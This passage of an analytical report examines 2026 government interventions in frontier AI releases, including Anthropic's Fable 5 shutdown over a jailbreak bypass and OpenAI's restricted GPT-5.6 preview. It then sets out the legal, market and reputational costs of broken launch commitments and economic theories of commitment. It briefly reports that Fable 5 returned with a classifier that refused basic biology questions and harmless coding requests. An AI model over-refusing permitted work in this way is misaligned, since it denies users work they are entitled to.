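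The government may have had reasons for the order besides the bypass. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court, after refusing to let it use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

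Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had anything to do with the order, but outsiders cannot test that denial. If the report about the NSA is right, part of the government wanted restrictions before the launch. But Anthropic says it had no indication of any such concern.

### What Anthropic gave to get its model back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by the following Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

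By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained that Fable 5 was worse at coding after its return and refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and a significant share of computing power for joint testing and research. It described some of these promises as continuing existing work, but a dispute over one narrow bypass still ended with commitments covering every future Anthropic model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security.

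### How OpenAI handled a request over GPT-5.6

OpenAI received its request before launch. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer or limit the number to about 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The preview began on 26 June. Sam Altman posted that it was "bad news" and that OpenAI had been planning an open launch.

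OpenAI's safety framework had not required the delay. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says that Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete attack on its own. OpenAI did say that benchmarks could miss some kinds of misuse, and gave that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Altman's post suggests that the company would have launched despite this uncertainty if the government had not made its request.

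OpenAI also described the government's role more mildly in public than to its staff. In its announcement, OpenAI said it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. The Information reported that Altman wrote in a memo to staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. It said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept good tools from users, including people who defend computer systems, but it accepted the preview as the best route to a wide release within weeks. CAISI ran further tests, OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, and the administration then cleared the wider release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI launched the models broadly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

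### The June executive order and the secret framework

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 launched. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), developers can voluntarily give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using a classified test of the models' hacking abilities.

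In the order, the 30-day window comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. A developer that uses the full window and then runs a partner stage would therefore need a nearly finished model well over a month before its public launch. Press reports often describe the window instead as 30 days before public release.

Trump gave agencies 60 days to design the details, so neither June case followed a settled procedure. The White House said in early August that it had completed the framework on time. It went through the framework with AI companies on 4 August but did not publish the text. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" information to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

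Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes leaked details of a government framework for closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks. A source familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, even though a developer cannot recall them after release.

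Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible. The government can then test something close to what the public will get, but it will raise any objections late, possibly after the developer has announced a release date.

Pressure to publish the framework grew through the autumn. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it on 1 September, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release it, and Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) described further demands in October.

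On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The records include a seven-page framework dated 31 July. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a much stronger claim than the official's remark in August. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on that argument in the documents it reviewed in early November.

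The government's list of withheld records also shows that the practice began more than a month before officials finished the framework. The list includes 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The first is dated 25 June, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview.

### What changes when the request comes from outside

When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss, people annoyed by the delay could blame OpenAI. Altman could blame the government for the GPT-5.6 delay, so customers had less reason to doubt OpenAI's next launch promise. Anthropic could not shift the blame as easily, because officials said it had brought the order on itself. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and been "overly confident".

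A developer whose model is late for ordinary reasons might also welcome a government request to delay, because it provides an excuse. If officials keep their reasons secret, customers cannot tell whether the delay was really for safety.

The public also learned less about the danger than it did from some voluntary delays. OpenAI later published the tests that led it to rate Astra as Critical. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic gave no specific details of the security concern, so Anthropic had to work out which report had prompted it. Secrecy is sometimes justified, since a detailed explanation of a working bypass could help attackers. But officials could have said how serious they thought the weakness was, and what Anthropic had to do to remove the restriction, without describing the bypass.

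Neither company had a clear route of appeal. Trump's order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. Anthropic might have had a case against the export controls. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the controls were on "very shaky legal ground" and that Lutnick had relied on powers Congress never designed for AI systems that people use over the internet. But a lawsuit could easily have outlasted the 19-day shutdown, and Anthropic got its model back by negotiating.

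OpenAI had even less to challenge in court, because officials had only made a request. An informal request avoids the disruption of an order, but it leaves no formal decision for a judge to review.

### The charge of informal licensing

Critics say these interventions amount to a licensing system that Congress never approved. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes this case in the most detail in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that the order against Anthropic showed every other developer what could happen if it refused, so OpenAI's consent two weeks later was voluntary "in name only". It also warns that under secret rules, a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's.

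The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and it wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict dangerous models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also complained of a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", but his concern was that it would burden developers more than the Biden administration's rules had.

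Officials reply that the process is voluntary. Trump's order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance before release. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied conducting oversight of AI models and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. An administration official told Axios that the restrictions reflected Mythos's unusual abilities and that other models then available did not pose the same threat.

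But the same official weakened the argument by adding that any future model at the level of Mythos or above would "need to go through the administration" before release. For the most capable models, that is hard to distinguish from a licence requirement. The disclaimer in Trump's order does not settle the matter either, because it limits only what officials can do under that section, and Lutnick acted under export-control law.

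The evidence that fear drove OpenAI's decision is weaker. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic lost Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It also had a commercial reason to agree, since a short preview with a good chance of approval was better than an open-ended dispute. Still, the company accepted stricter terms than it had expected, and Anthropic's public model was offline at the time.

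### Agreeing early or being forced later

OpenAI lost 13 days of wide sales but kept some customers throughout, and nobody lost a model they had already started using. Anthropic lost all its Fable 5 customers for 19 days and then returned with a more restrictive product. A British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Politicians in France and Britain cited the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI, so it may hurt other US developers too.

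Anthropic had given the government access before launch and says it heard no objection. OpenAI could agree to a limited release because officials asked for one while the company could still change its plans without taking anything away from users. Anthropic had no equivalent request to accept before 9 June, so it would be too simple to conclude that it should have cooperated earlier.

Agreeing early also has a less visible drawback. If a developer delays without hearing a specific reason, officials have less need to give one next time, and a rival that insists on evidence looks reckless by comparison. OpenAI tried to limit this effect by saying publicly that it was making a short-term exception.

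After officials complained about Fable 5, Anthropic could have voluntarily suspended it for a few days, under protest, while it tested the bypass. Customers would still have lost access, but Anthropic would have had a better chance of deciding when to restore it. The source familiar with the government's thinking said a pause or a fix would have prevented the order, although that is easy to claim afterwards. Anthropic feared that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would set a standard no developer could meet. A pause with a published end date would have conceded much less, but Anthropic says it had 90 minutes to consider one and did not know what the threat was.

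## What does breaking a release commitment cost?

A developer that breaks a release commitment can lose lawsuits, market value, sales and the trust of people who believed it. Most measurements of these losses come from phones, ordinary product delays and military threats, not from AI models held back for safety. Apple agreed to pay $250 million over a version of Siri that it advertised and did not ship. Companies that announced product delays in the 1980s and early 1990s lost about 5% of their market value on average. In a survey experiment about foreign policy, a president who abandoned a public threat lost 22 points of approval, but one who did so because of new information gained 14.

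### Apple's $250 million settlement

Apple presented a more capable Siri in June 2024 and advertised it when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September. In March 2025 it postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements, which had run for several months (Gioino, 2026, *Apple promised a smarter Siri, but a lawsuit says it didn’t deliver*). The US advertising industry's watchdog found that Apple had falsely suggested the new Siri was "available now", CTV News reported. The complaint in the buyers' lawsuit cited a Morgan Stanley survey in which potential iPhone buyers looked forward to the improved Siri more than any other feature.

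Apple settled on 5 May 2026. The plaintiffs' *Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Settlement* (2026) describes a cash fund of $250 million, none of which goes back to Apple if few people file claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) defines the class as US residents who bought, other than for resale, any iPhone 16 model, an iPhone 15 Pro or an iPhone 15 Pro Max in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Some iPhone owners could get up to $95 payment* put the number of phones at about 37 million.

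Each claimant would normally receive $25 per phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. Judge Noël Wise thought payments were unlikely to get near $95 because the parties planned to notify buyers so thoroughly. *Judge Grants Preliminary OK To $250M Settlement For Apple's Misleading AI Claims* (Mealey's, 2026) estimates lawyers' fees at $70 million, which would leave $180 million before other expenses. That would cover $25 payments on only 7.2 million phones, or about a fifth of those eligible. The settlement costs Apple less than $7 per eligible phone.

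Five of the plaintiffs objected that some buyers had much more valuable claims than others. Wise disagreed, because the missing features were worth the same on every eligible phone. She gave the settlement preliminary approval on 17 July 2026 and set the final hearing for 29 September 2027, so nobody will be paid before then.

Apple admitted no wrongdoing, and Wise did not rule on whether it had broken the law. The settlement therefore shows what Apple would pay to end the case, which is weaker evidence than a verdict. The buyers' lawyers at Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy call it one of the largest settlements in a false advertising case (*250 Million Settlement Proposed in Apple AI False Advertising Case*). They have an interest in saying so, but if they are right, most companies that advertise something they can't deliver pay much less.

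### Why selling an undelivered feature differs from missing a date

The buyers who sued Apple argued that it had misled them into paying a premium, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). If someone pays $800 for a phone that would have been worth $780 without the promised feature, they are $20 worse off on the day of purchase. The later announcement of a delay only reveals the loss.

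When OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025, developers who had planned around it may have wasted some time, but they had paid no premium because the model was free.

An AI developer could still end up in Apple's position, for example by selling annual subscriptions on the promise of a model due in three months. Subscribers who pay monthly have a weaker complaint. Someone who joined ChatGPT in November 2025 because Sam Altman had promised erotica in December could cancel in January and would have lost a month or two of fees.

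A good safety reason would not necessarily defeat a claim like the one against Apple. The buyers' loss would be the same whether the company held the feature back because it was dangerous or because it didn't work. The reason might matter to a judge deciding whether the company had acted dishonestly, but a refund would address the loss more directly. So the legal cost depends heavily on what the developer sold before it changed its plans. Apple had been selling the phones for six months when it announced the delay.

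### What US law protects when a forecast fails

Shareholders can also lose money by relying on a release date. Gioino reported in May 2026 that South Korea's National Pension Service was leading a separate class action alleging that Apple's AI delays had cost investors billions of dollars. Apple was asking the court to dismiss the case.

US securities law gives public companies considerable protection when they miss a planned release date. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company can defeat a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement, such as a planned launch date, if it identified the statement as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without adequate warnings, investors must prove that whoever made the statement actually knew it was false.

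The warnings have to be specific enough to be useful. Investors learn much more from "We plan to release the model in June, but we will delay it if our tests find that it can attack computer systems unaided" than from a general statement that plans may change. The law also protects only statements about the future. A warning about uncertainty doesn't help a company that falsely says a model has already passed its safety tests.

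New risk information can therefore quickly change a company's legal position. If a chief executive announces a June launch on Monday and believes it will happen, that is an honest forecast. But if testers report on Tuesday that the model needs two more months of safeguards, and the chief executive repeats the June date to investors on Wednesday, the company may no longer have a defence. It also cannot rely on a warning that a delay "could" happen, because courts have treated warnings about hypothetical problems as misleading when the problem had already occurred. Under securities law, promptly announcing a delay is usually safer than leaving the old date uncorrected.

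The protection has several gaps that matter to AI developers. It covers only companies that already file regular reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which excludes most private companies. It doesn't stop the SEC from suing, and it doesn't affect consumer claims such as the one against Apple. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public.

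### What Anthropic has told its investors

That last exclusion applies to Anthropic, which filed for an initial public offering on 26 October 2026. Courts may still consider whether warnings made a company's forecasts less misleading, so Anthropic has good reason to warn investors at length. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that warnings fill nearly a third of the 335-page filing.

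*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) highlights several risks that Anthropic disclosed to investors. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. It also said that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, choose other suppliers or demand extra protection in their contracts. A customer who lost access to Fable 5 for 19 days in June might reasonably want similar protection.

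Anthropic's directors have legal room to accept lower profits to delay a model's release, though they aren't required to. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company on its cover as a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

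Shareholders would have little power to overrule a decision to delay a release. Once the offering is complete, a company controlled by Anthropic's seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board. Investors who dislike a delay can't easily replace the people who ordered it, but they can sell their shares, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reduce the value of its employees' stock.

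In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who writes detailed reviews of AI developers' documents, concluded that Anthropic was trying to sound as normal as possible to investors and was playing down its willingness to "pay real costs for safety". In his reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company, but will adopt broader measures to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. If he is right, investors may be less prepared for a long safety delay than the company's public statements about AI risk would suggest, and could react worse to one.

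### How delays affect share prices

Economists estimate the effect of news on a company's value with an event study. They compare how a share performed around an announcement with how it would probably have performed otherwise. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α is its usual return when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from trading before the announcement. If a share with an α of zero and a β of 1 falls by 6% on a day when the market falls by 1%, its abnormal return is −5%. Averaging abnormal returns over many companies removes much of the effect of unrelated news about any one of them.

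Hendricks and Singhal (1997) used this method in *Delays in New Product Introductions and the Market Value of the Firm* to study 101 companies that had publicly announced that a new product would be late. They found an average abnormal return of −5.25%. At that rate, a company worth $100 billion would lose $5.25 billion in market value, or 21 times what Apple agreed to pay iPhone buyers.

Only part of such a loss comes from the broken promise. Investors also expect later sales, higher development costs and more time for competitors to catch up. A delay often reveals engineering problems, which may make investors doubt the company's other products. Hendricks and Singhal measured all these effects together. They could study only delays that companies announced, and companies may be more likely to announce the serious ones.

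Announcing a product early also has financial benefits, which helps explain why companies take the risk. *New Product Preannouncements and Shareholder Value* (Sorescu, Shankar and Kushwaha, 2007) found that share prices rose in the short run only when the company gave specific information about the product. Longer-run returns were positive only for companies that kept investors informed of the product's progress. The details that make an announcement valuable to investors, such as a date or a list of features, also make a broken commitment easy to see.

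It is unclear whether the 5% figure would apply to a safety delay, because an ordinary delay rarely comes with evidence that the product is more powerful than expected. When OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026, it said publicly that the model might be better at hacking than anything it had built before. Some investors could have taken that as good news about the company's technology, while others might have worried about restrictions, lawsuits and expensive safeguards, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

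Anthropic's shares did not yet trade publicly when it withdrew Fable 5, so there is no share price from which to estimate the cost, but its revenue gives a rough indication of how customers behaved afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 45% more than in the previous quarter. He considered this disappointing by the company's standards and mentioned several possible causes, including unpopular models, concerns about Fable's data retention, and competition from Astra. He did not list the June shutdown among them. Such growth makes a mass departure of customers unlikely, although Anthropic might have grown faster without the shutdown.

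Sales lost during a delay may matter more than any punishment for breaking a promise. Anthropic earns $16.8 billion a quarter, or about $183 million a day. Suppose a new model would raise that by 5%. A 27-day delay, the time between OpenAI's warning about Astra and the release, would then cost about $250 million in revenue, as much as Apple's entire settlement. A developer would lose that money even if everyone agreed the delay was justified. Anthropic could afford it, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, but a smaller developer might not.

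### What happens to leaders who back down

Political scientists have studied broken public commitments more closely than economists have, mainly in foreign policy. They use the term "audience cost" for the support a leader loses at home by failing to follow through. Real crises are a poor guide to its size, because leaders who expect to lose a lot of support avoid making threats they might have to abandon. So researchers run experiments in which they describe an invented crisis to members of the public and vary what the president does.

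Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), recruited 2,226 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They all read about a foreign country invading its neighbour. Some read that the US president had threatened to send troops, and others that the president had said the United States would stay out. They then learned whether the president had sent troops, and said whether they approved of how the president handled the situation.

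The researchers randomly assigned people to six groups of about 370. In the scenario for two groups, the president changed course after receiving new information about whether intervention was in the country's interests, and military experts agreed with the change.

| What the president did | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force, then did not use it | 29% |
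| Threatened force, then did not use it because of new information | 65% |
| Threatened force, and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force because of new information | 51% |

A president who abandoned a threat without explanation scored 22 points lower than one who stayed out all along, with a 95% confidence interval of 16 to 30 points. The president sent no troops in either case, so the difference measures the penalty for saying one thing and doing another. A president who broke a promise to stay out scored 12 points lower than one who threatened force and used it.

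Levy and colleagues also asked why people disapproved. Worries that other countries would no longer believe American threats and promises explained much of the penalty, while doubts about the president's competence explained less. A developer that breaks a release commitment faces a similar loss of credibility, since people are less likely to believe its next announcement.

A developer that postpones a promised model is roughly like the president who threatened force and then held back, because both announced an action and did not take it. A developer that releases a model after promising to withhold it until it was safe is closer to the president who promised restraint and then sent troops. The experiment is therefore relevant to both release and safety commitments, although the comparison is loose.

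### How much a good reason helps

New information raised approval of a president who abandoned a threat from 29% to 65%, which was 14 points higher than approval of a president who had never made the threat. People apparently gave the president some credit for responding to evidence. For a president who broke a promise to stay out, new information raised approval by 10 points. That left it 2 points below approval of a consistent president, a difference that could be due to chance.

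Levy and colleagues varied the information, an idea they took from an earlier experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012). In that study every president who made a threat later backed down, and some did so after receiving new information. Approval was 39% for a president who backed down with new information and 33% for one who never threatened to intervene. Levy and colleagues note that this 6-point gain was not statistically significant. In both studies, a good reason could remove the penalty, but the large bonus in the later study is less certain.

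The new information in these experiments was unusually persuasive because people also read that military experts had agreed with the president's decision. Levy and colleagues ran a smaller follow-up that tested the new intelligence and the expert agreement separately. Each reduced the penalty on its own, the intelligence slightly more. This is encouraging for a developer that finds a danger in its own tests before any outsider has confirmed it.

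A later attempt to repeat the main experiment succeeded only in part. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022) describes a replication from July and August 2021 that again found a penalty for abandoning a threat. But people were no less supportive of a president who broke a promise to stay out than of one who behaved consistently. The paper suggests that the importance of consistency may depend on the period or context. Joe Biden was then withdrawing American troops from Afghanistan, so the public may have been thinking about foreign wars differently from in 2014, though this is speculation.

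Most of these experiments described an unnamed president. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, tested whether the result held for leaders people already had strong opinions about. During the 2016 presidential transition, they told some people that the leader was Donald Trump, others that it was Barack Obama, and others only that it was "The President". Republicans and Democrats penalised Trump equally for backing down from a threat. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the penalty by saying backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted the explanation.

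This last result suggests that an explanation can help even a leader who lacks a good reputation, which matters for AI companies because many people distrust them. But a president can plausibly claim to be acting for the whole country. When a company says that it delayed a product for the public's benefit, people may suspect that the product wasn't ready.

### Would AI customers react the same way?

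The experiments support the fairly narrow conclusion that people dislike it when a leader's actions contradict an earlier public statement, but dislike it much less when they hear a good reason. There is no obvious reason this would not also apply to company leaders. The effect may differ in size, though, so there is little basis for expecting a developer to gain 14 points of approval by explaining a safety delay.

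The people in the experiments had no personal stake in the invented crisis, whereas a software company may have hired staff or turned down other suppliers because it was counting on a promised model. A good explanation may keep that customer's respect, but the developer could still lose the contract. Participants also gave their opinions a few minutes after reading about a single decision, so the experiments can't show how trust changes after a second or third delay. Someone who doubted OpenAI's explanation for the first gpt-oss delay, for example, might have given less weight to the safety reason for the second.

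The most important difference between the experiments and a real delay is probably that participants were told the new information as fact, while customers have to decide whether to believe the developer. OpenAI's explanations for postponing ChatGPT's adult mode kept shifting, which gave outsiders little reason to believe any one of them. When it delayed Astra, OpenAI published test results, and an outside security company reported its own. The Astra delay is closer to the conditions of the experiments because people could check at least some of the reasons for it.

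The results are less reassuring about safety commitments. Read literally, the 2021 replication would suggest that a developer loses no public support by promising restraint and then releasing a model anyway, but participants never learned how the president's intervention turned out. If a developer releases a model it had promised to withhold and somebody is hurt, accounts of what went wrong will include the broken promise.

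Specialists also notice when a developer weakens a safety commitment, even before anyone is harmed. When Anthropic revised its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Mowshowitz accused it in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* of "taking back their commitment to not release potentially unsafe models". In his reading, Anthropic now promises to hold back only while it is ahead of its competitors. Far fewer people hear such criticism than hear about a missed launch date, but they include researchers Anthropic may want to hire and officials who decide how much to trust its assurances.

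No experiment seems to have tested how people respond when an AI company delays a model for safety. Researchers could run one fairly easily by showing people a launch announcement and then telling each person one of four outcomes, chosen at random: the company released the model on time, delayed it without explanation, delayed it for unspecified safety reasons, or delayed it after publishing a test result that an outside evaluator had confirmed. They could then ask participants how likely the company was to meet its next launch date, and whether they would trust it if it called a future model safe. A developer that delays a model for safety may well score worse on the first question and better on the second.

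## What does the theory of commitment say about breaking a promise?

People often make commitments because they expect to be tempted later. A firm launch date can stop a developer from postponing a model forever, and a safety framework can stop it from shipping one too soon. Economists who study such commitments generally conclude that a good one should hold under ordinary pressure but allow exceptions in an emergency. They disagree about how to allow for emergencies without making the commitment less believable.

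### Why anyone would give up a choice

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict, argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up an option can be an advantage. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy that sees the bridge burn knows the army will fight and may decide not to attack. The burnt bridge is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes abandoning a plan or makes it impossible.

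Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described a related problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. People build houses there anyway, because they realise that the government will want to protect the houses once there are enough of them. Economists call the government's plan time-inconsistent because it was the best plan when announced, but abandoning it becomes attractive later.

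*Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) points out that this can happen to a government with the best intentions. It also distinguishes physical barriers, such as a burnt bridge, from commitments that a policymaker could drop at any time but would be punished politically for dropping. A launch date is usually the weaker kind, since the developer can always postpone and only the consequences of postponing hold it to the date.

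A commitment can be partly believable. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) describes a central bank that makes the best possible plan, is always tempted to abandon it, and gives in with a fixed probability that the public knows. Similarly, a customer who thinks a developer misses one launch date in four can plan around that.

### Lohmann's model of a rule that can bend

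Economists have worked out the theory of commitment mostly for inflation. A government can briefly raise output by creating more inflation than people expected. But people anticipate this and demand higher wages, so the country ends up with more inflation and no extra output. A believable promise of low inflation would solve the problem, but if the promise were too rigid, the government couldn't respond to a severe recession.

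Lohmann addressed this conflict in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992). Her model builds on a standard measure of how badly the economy is doing, which Walsh (2017), in *Monetary Theory and Policy*, writes in roughly this form:

loss = ½λ(y − yₙ − k)² + ½π²

Here π is inflation, y is output, and yₙ is the level output would normally reach. The government wants output to be k above that level, and λ measures how much it cares about output compared with inflation. The formula squares the distance from each target, so missing a target by twice as much counts four times as much.

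Output depends on surprises:

y = yₙ + a(π − πᵉ) + e

The term πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and a is how strongly unexpected inflation raises output. The term e is a shock that nobody can predict, such as a sudden fall in productivity. In the version of the model in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness* (Eijffinger and Hoeberichts, 1998), people first fix their expectations, then the shock arrives, and then the central banker chooses inflation. A release decision can follow the same order if the developer announces a release, then learns new information about the risks, and then chooses whether to launch.

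Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. Suppose a, λ and k all equal 1, and the banker gives inflation three times the weight that society gives it. Average inflation then falls from 1% to a third of 1%, but the banker responds to shocks only half as strongly as the government would.

Lohmann added an option for the government to override the banker at a fixed cost. Suppose output would fall short of the government's target by S if inflation were zero. With the numbers above, and with expectations already fixed, the government would choose inflation of S/2 and the banker would choose S/4. Under the loss formula, the government therefore gains S²/16 by overriding. If an override costs 1, it is worthwhile only when S is greater than 4.

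| Shortfall (S) | Inflation the banker prefers | Inflation the government prefers | Government's gain from overriding | Inflation that results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

When the shortfall is 8, the banker can see that the government is about to step in, so the banker raises inflation from 2 to 3, just enough that overriding would leave the government no better off. The government never uses its power to override, but that power changes what the banker does. The banker keeps to the usual policy unless a shock is extreme.

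*Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique* (Geraats, 2007) uses a version of the model in which a larger penalty for overriding the banker widens the range within which the government leaves the banker alone. If there were no penalty, the banker would have no independence and the original inflation problem would return. If the penalty were prohibitive, the country would be stuck with the banker's policy in any disaster. Lohmann concluded that overriding should carry a penalty, but not a prohibitive one.

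### Applying the model to a launch

| In Lohmann's model | In a release decision |
|---|---|
| A policy of low inflation | The announced launch |
| The temptation to create surprise inflation | The temptation to keep postponing |
| A shock to output | New risk information |
| Society's loss | Harm caused by the release, plus what users lose by waiting |
| The cost of overriding the banker | The credibility cost of breaking the release commitment |
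| A banker who bends to avoid an override | A developer that launches on time but restricts access |

On this reading, a developer should keep its release date despite minor worries and miss it for serious ones. It is useful that missing a date damages the developer's credibility somewhat, because nobody would rely on a date that the developer could miss without consequence. The table's last row also suggests that a developer can often adjust the release rather than choose between a full launch and none.

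The comparison has several weaknesses, most of which make it unsafe to leave the decision to the developer's own calculation. Lohmann's government cares about society's entire loss, but a developer loses the sales from a delay and may pay for only a small part of the harm from a dangerous release. Suppose a launch would cause $500 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear $50 million, and a delay would cost it $100 million. The developer would lose money by delaying, even though the delay would benefit society overall.

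OpenAI also lacks the equivalent of a fully independent central banker, because its leaders can overrule its safety committee. Walsh notes a similar problem with central banks, since appointing a tough banker works only if the government can commit to not replacing them. Such arrangements work better when any change has to be made in public. New Zealand's government, for example, could renegotiate its central bank's inflation target only in public, which gave it a reason not to. California's requirement that developers publish and justify changes to their safety frameworks could work the same way.

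The government in Lohmann's model can also see the shock. A developer's executives may not understand a test result well enough to judge it, and the public may never see it. Geraats found that a government is more reluctant to overrule a central bank when it can't observe the shocks the bank is responding to. Executives might defer to their safety team for the same reason, but the secrecy that protects the team from being overruled may also make the company less credible to outsiders.

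Finally, the model starts over each year, whereas a release may be permanent. Haubrich and Ritter (1995), in *Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules*, study a government that can adopt a permanent zero-inflation rule today or keep the option of adopting it later. In their numerical example, if the government compares only today's losses, it adopts the rule whenever the shock is smaller than about 1.22. If it also counts the value of being able to wait, it adopts the rule only for shocks smaller than 1.02. It then waits about 30% of the time, although the rule is better on average.

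Delay has a similar extra value for a developer, because it can still release a postponed model later but can't take back open weights once it has published them. The more uncertain the danger, the more valuable delay becomes. Haubrich and Ritter also found that a government with a rule already in place has reason to wait before abandoning it. A developer can likewise run more tests before announcing a delay, but only until launch day.

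### When an escape clause makes things worse

The economist Obstfeld (1991) showed in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* how an escape clause meant for emergencies can backfire. He considered a government that fixes its currency's exchange rate but can devalue in a crisis if it accepts political damage.

Workers who expect a devaluation demand higher wages to protect themselves from rising prices. Higher wages increase unemployment while the exchange rate stays fixed, so a smaller shock is enough to make devaluation worthwhile for the government, and the workers turn out to be right. If they had expected the fixed rate to last, wages would have been lower and the government would have had less reason to devalue.

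In one of Obstfeld's examples, the same escape clause with the same political cost can therefore lead to two very different outcomes:

| | No devaluation allowed | Escape clause, confident public | Escape clause, nervous public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of devaluation in each period | 0% | 13.5% | 44.6% |
| Average devaluation people expect | 0% | 0.48% | 1.75% |
| Society's loss on Obstfeld's scale | 2.16 | 1.90 | 2.65 |

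The clause improves on a rigid rule if people trust the government to use it rarely. If they don't, the country is better off without the clause. Another example has three possible outcomes, and in the worst one the government devalues almost every time.

A similar feedback loop could undermine a launch date. If business customers expect a developer to invoke its safety clause, they may not prepare for the model, so launching on time becomes less valuable. The developer's engineers may also work less urgently if they expect the date to slip. Both reactions leave the developer with less to lose from a delay, so it may accept a weaker safety reason for one.

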